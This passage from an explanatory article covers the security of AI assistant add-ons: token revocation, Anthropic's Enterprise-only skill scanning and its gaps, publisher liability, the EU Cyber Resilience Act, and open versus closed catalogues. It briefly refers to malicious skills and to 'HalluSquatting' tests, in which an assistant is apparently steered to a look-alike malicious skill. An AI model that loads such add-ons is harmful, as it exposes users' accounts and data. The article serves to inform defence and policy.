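Disabling an add-on doesn't necessarily end its access to accounts. In the invoice example, the mail service issued a token that may be stored on the developer's server. If the user only deletes the add-on from the assistant, the developer can keep reading mail until the token expires or someone revokes it. Anthropic tells users they can revoke Claude's access in the outside service's settings. If the add-on's server has its own connection to the mail service, the user has to revoke that too. Some services accept certain tokens until they expire, even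 after a user withdraws consent, so short-lived tokens limit the damage.

Revoking tokens doesn't stop an attacker from using stolen passwords. Zahn advises anyone who finds signs of TrojanPony to reinstall Windows and then use a clean device to change every password and token that was on the infected computer. These steps can't recover documents the attacker has already copied.

All of this depends on the user learning about the problem. A store can notify people who installed a skill from it, but nobody has a list of those who copied the skill from GitHub or received it from a colleague. Many of them are likely to get no warning other than an article like Zahn's.

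### Who gets the malware scan

Novaknown reported on 23 November 2026 that Anthropic checks Claude's add-ons for malware only for companies on its Enterprise plan. That plan requires at least 20 seats, while companies can buy the cheaper Team plan for two people. A company of ten would therefore have to pay for 20 seats to get the malware checks.

Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a scanner, available only on Enterprise plans, that examines skills and plugins when someone in an organisation uploads or edits them. Plugins in Anthropic's public directory get a separate check, for which Anthropic states no plan requirement. Anthropic runs a security scan on each submitted version and publishes only versions that pass or that a reviewer has cleared.

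| Add-on | Does Anthropic scan it? |
|---|---|
| Plugin in Anthropic's public directory | Yes, each version before publication |
| Skill or plugin uploaded on an Enterprise plan | Yes, if the organisation has scanning on, with some exceptions |
| Skill or plugin uploaded on a Team plan | No |
| Skill uploaded through Anthropic's programming interface | No |
| Tool server connected by an Enterprise customer | Not by the Enterprise scanner |

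Novaknown's claim is therefore right about files that employees bring in themselves but too broad for Claude add-ons as a whole. The gap still matters, because a small company would want to check a skill from an unknown GitHub repository. Novaknown adds that administrators on the Team plan can't open the skills their employees create and have no log of which skills ran, so they can't easily check skills by hand either.

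Even on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic doesn't scan skills that were already in the organisation when scanning began, skills shared through a connected tool server, or skills in organisations with certain data arrangements, including those that manage their own encryption keys. Some of the excluded customers presumably handle very sensitive data. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* advises companies that upload skills through the programming interface to rely on a review checklist and fixed versions.

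The scanner returns a pass, a warning or a failure, usually within two minutes. A failed skill stays blocked unless an owner, or someone else with permission, allows that version. Anthropic says a pass does not guarantee safety. The scanner looks for add-ons built to misuse their access, so an add-on written without bad intent can pass even if it has a serious flaw.

### Who is answerable

When an add-on harms someone, the publisher is the obvious party to blame, and the providers' terms also make the publisher responsible. Developers who list software with Anthropic agree to cover any claims against the company that arise from that software. They must also have a way to receive reports of security flaws, and must investigate them with reasonable care. Anthropic may test or remove any listing but accepts no obligation to monitor it.

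Such a promise has some value when an established business makes it, but is useless from a criminal with a disposable account. It protects Anthropic rather than the user whose password was stolen. Verifying publishers also matters because a victim can't bring a claim against someone nobody can identify.

The store controls what it lists, how prominently it displays each listing and how fast it responds to problems. Anthropic gives some plugins an "Anthropic Verified" badge after an additional quality and safety review, but it warns that there are limits to what it can review and tells people to install plugins only from developers they trust. A home user who sees the badge may reasonably think someone else has already checked whether the developer can be trusted.

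An employer decides which add-ons its staff may connect and what those add-ons can reach. It is also responsible when it overrides a scanner, because an owner who allows a blocked skill removes the warning for everyone with access to that version. Individual users are responsible for what they approve, but they have the least information. In the HalluSquatting tests, the user had asked for the right skill.

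The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, is beginning to settle some of these questions for software that businesses supply on the EU market. Its first duties for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and must also inform affected users. These duties also apply to products already on the market.

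Most of the remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws, make default settings secure and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Many of the tool servers described earlier that were built carelessly but without malice would not meet these requirements.

How the Act applies depends on the type of add-on:

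- A tool server that a company sells for use on customers' computers is fairly clearly covered.
- A remote server is covered when it is part of such a product and the product needs it to work. A purely online service generally falls under other EU rules.
- A programmer who shares a free, open-source server without making money from it is outside the manufacturer's duties. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter ones.
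- A skill containing only written instructions is a doubtful case, because the Act defines software as computer code.

A store may also have duties as a distributor if it supplies software commercially, but hosting open-source code in a public repository doesn't make it a distributor. The Act should help most with flaws in legitimate products, because a criminal who publishes a fake skill won't comply with the 24-hour reporting rule.

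### Open and closed catalogues

An open catalogue lets anyone publish with little or no review. This suits small developers and produces tools for needs that large companies would ignore. It also lets a catalogue grow very large. Yuan and colleagues report that SkillsMP alone lists more than 1.7 million skills. Malicious publishers can hide in a catalogue of that size, and users have to judge each skill themselves or leave the choice to an assistant.

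A closed catalogue contains only add-ons that meet the provider's rules. The provider can require publishers to give their real identity, refuse skills that fetch their instructions from elsewhere, and remove offenders. Some harmful add-ons will still get through, as they do in the Chrome and phone app stores.

The burden on a small developer is mostly time. Anthropic charges nothing for a place in its connector directory, requires no negotiated contract and says it doesn't offer favoured companies a faster review. But under its policy, it asks developers for support channels, documentation, a test account with sample data and at least three working examples, plus a privacy policy if the software collects user data or connects to a remote service. A company with a legal department can meet these requirements easily, but they might deter someone who wrote a free tool over a weekend. Each wait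 for a review adds to the delay.

Closed catalogues also let a provider decide which businesses can reach its users. Anthropic excludes software that transfers money, shows advertisements or uses AI to generate images, video or audio, except for certain design tools or with written permission. The ban on money transfers has a clear safety purpose. The ban on media generation may reflect concerns about misuse, but it also keeps out a class of AI companies, and the provider alone decides on exceptions.

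Control over where a plugin appears in a directory can matter as much as control over whether it is admitted. OpenAI selects the plugins shown on the main pages of ChatGPT's directory, and developers can't apply. People can find other plugins only through a direct link or by searching for them by name. OpenAI also lets only trusted developers with whom it has an established relationship use a separate server address for each customer. These choices can protect users from obscure or badly run add-ons, but they would also let a provider disadvantage a competitor without formally excluding it.

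In the EU, Apple partly separates checking apps for malware from deciding who may publish them. Since March 2024, iPhone users there have been able to install apps from other companies' stores, but Apple still checks those apps for malware and other basic problems. An assistant's provider could similarly scan every skill at installation, whatever its source, and keep a list of known malicious files that the assistant will not load. Anthropic already scans uploaded skills for many Enterprise customers. Offering the same check on every plan would protect people who use open catalogues without giving Anthropic more say over who may publish in them.
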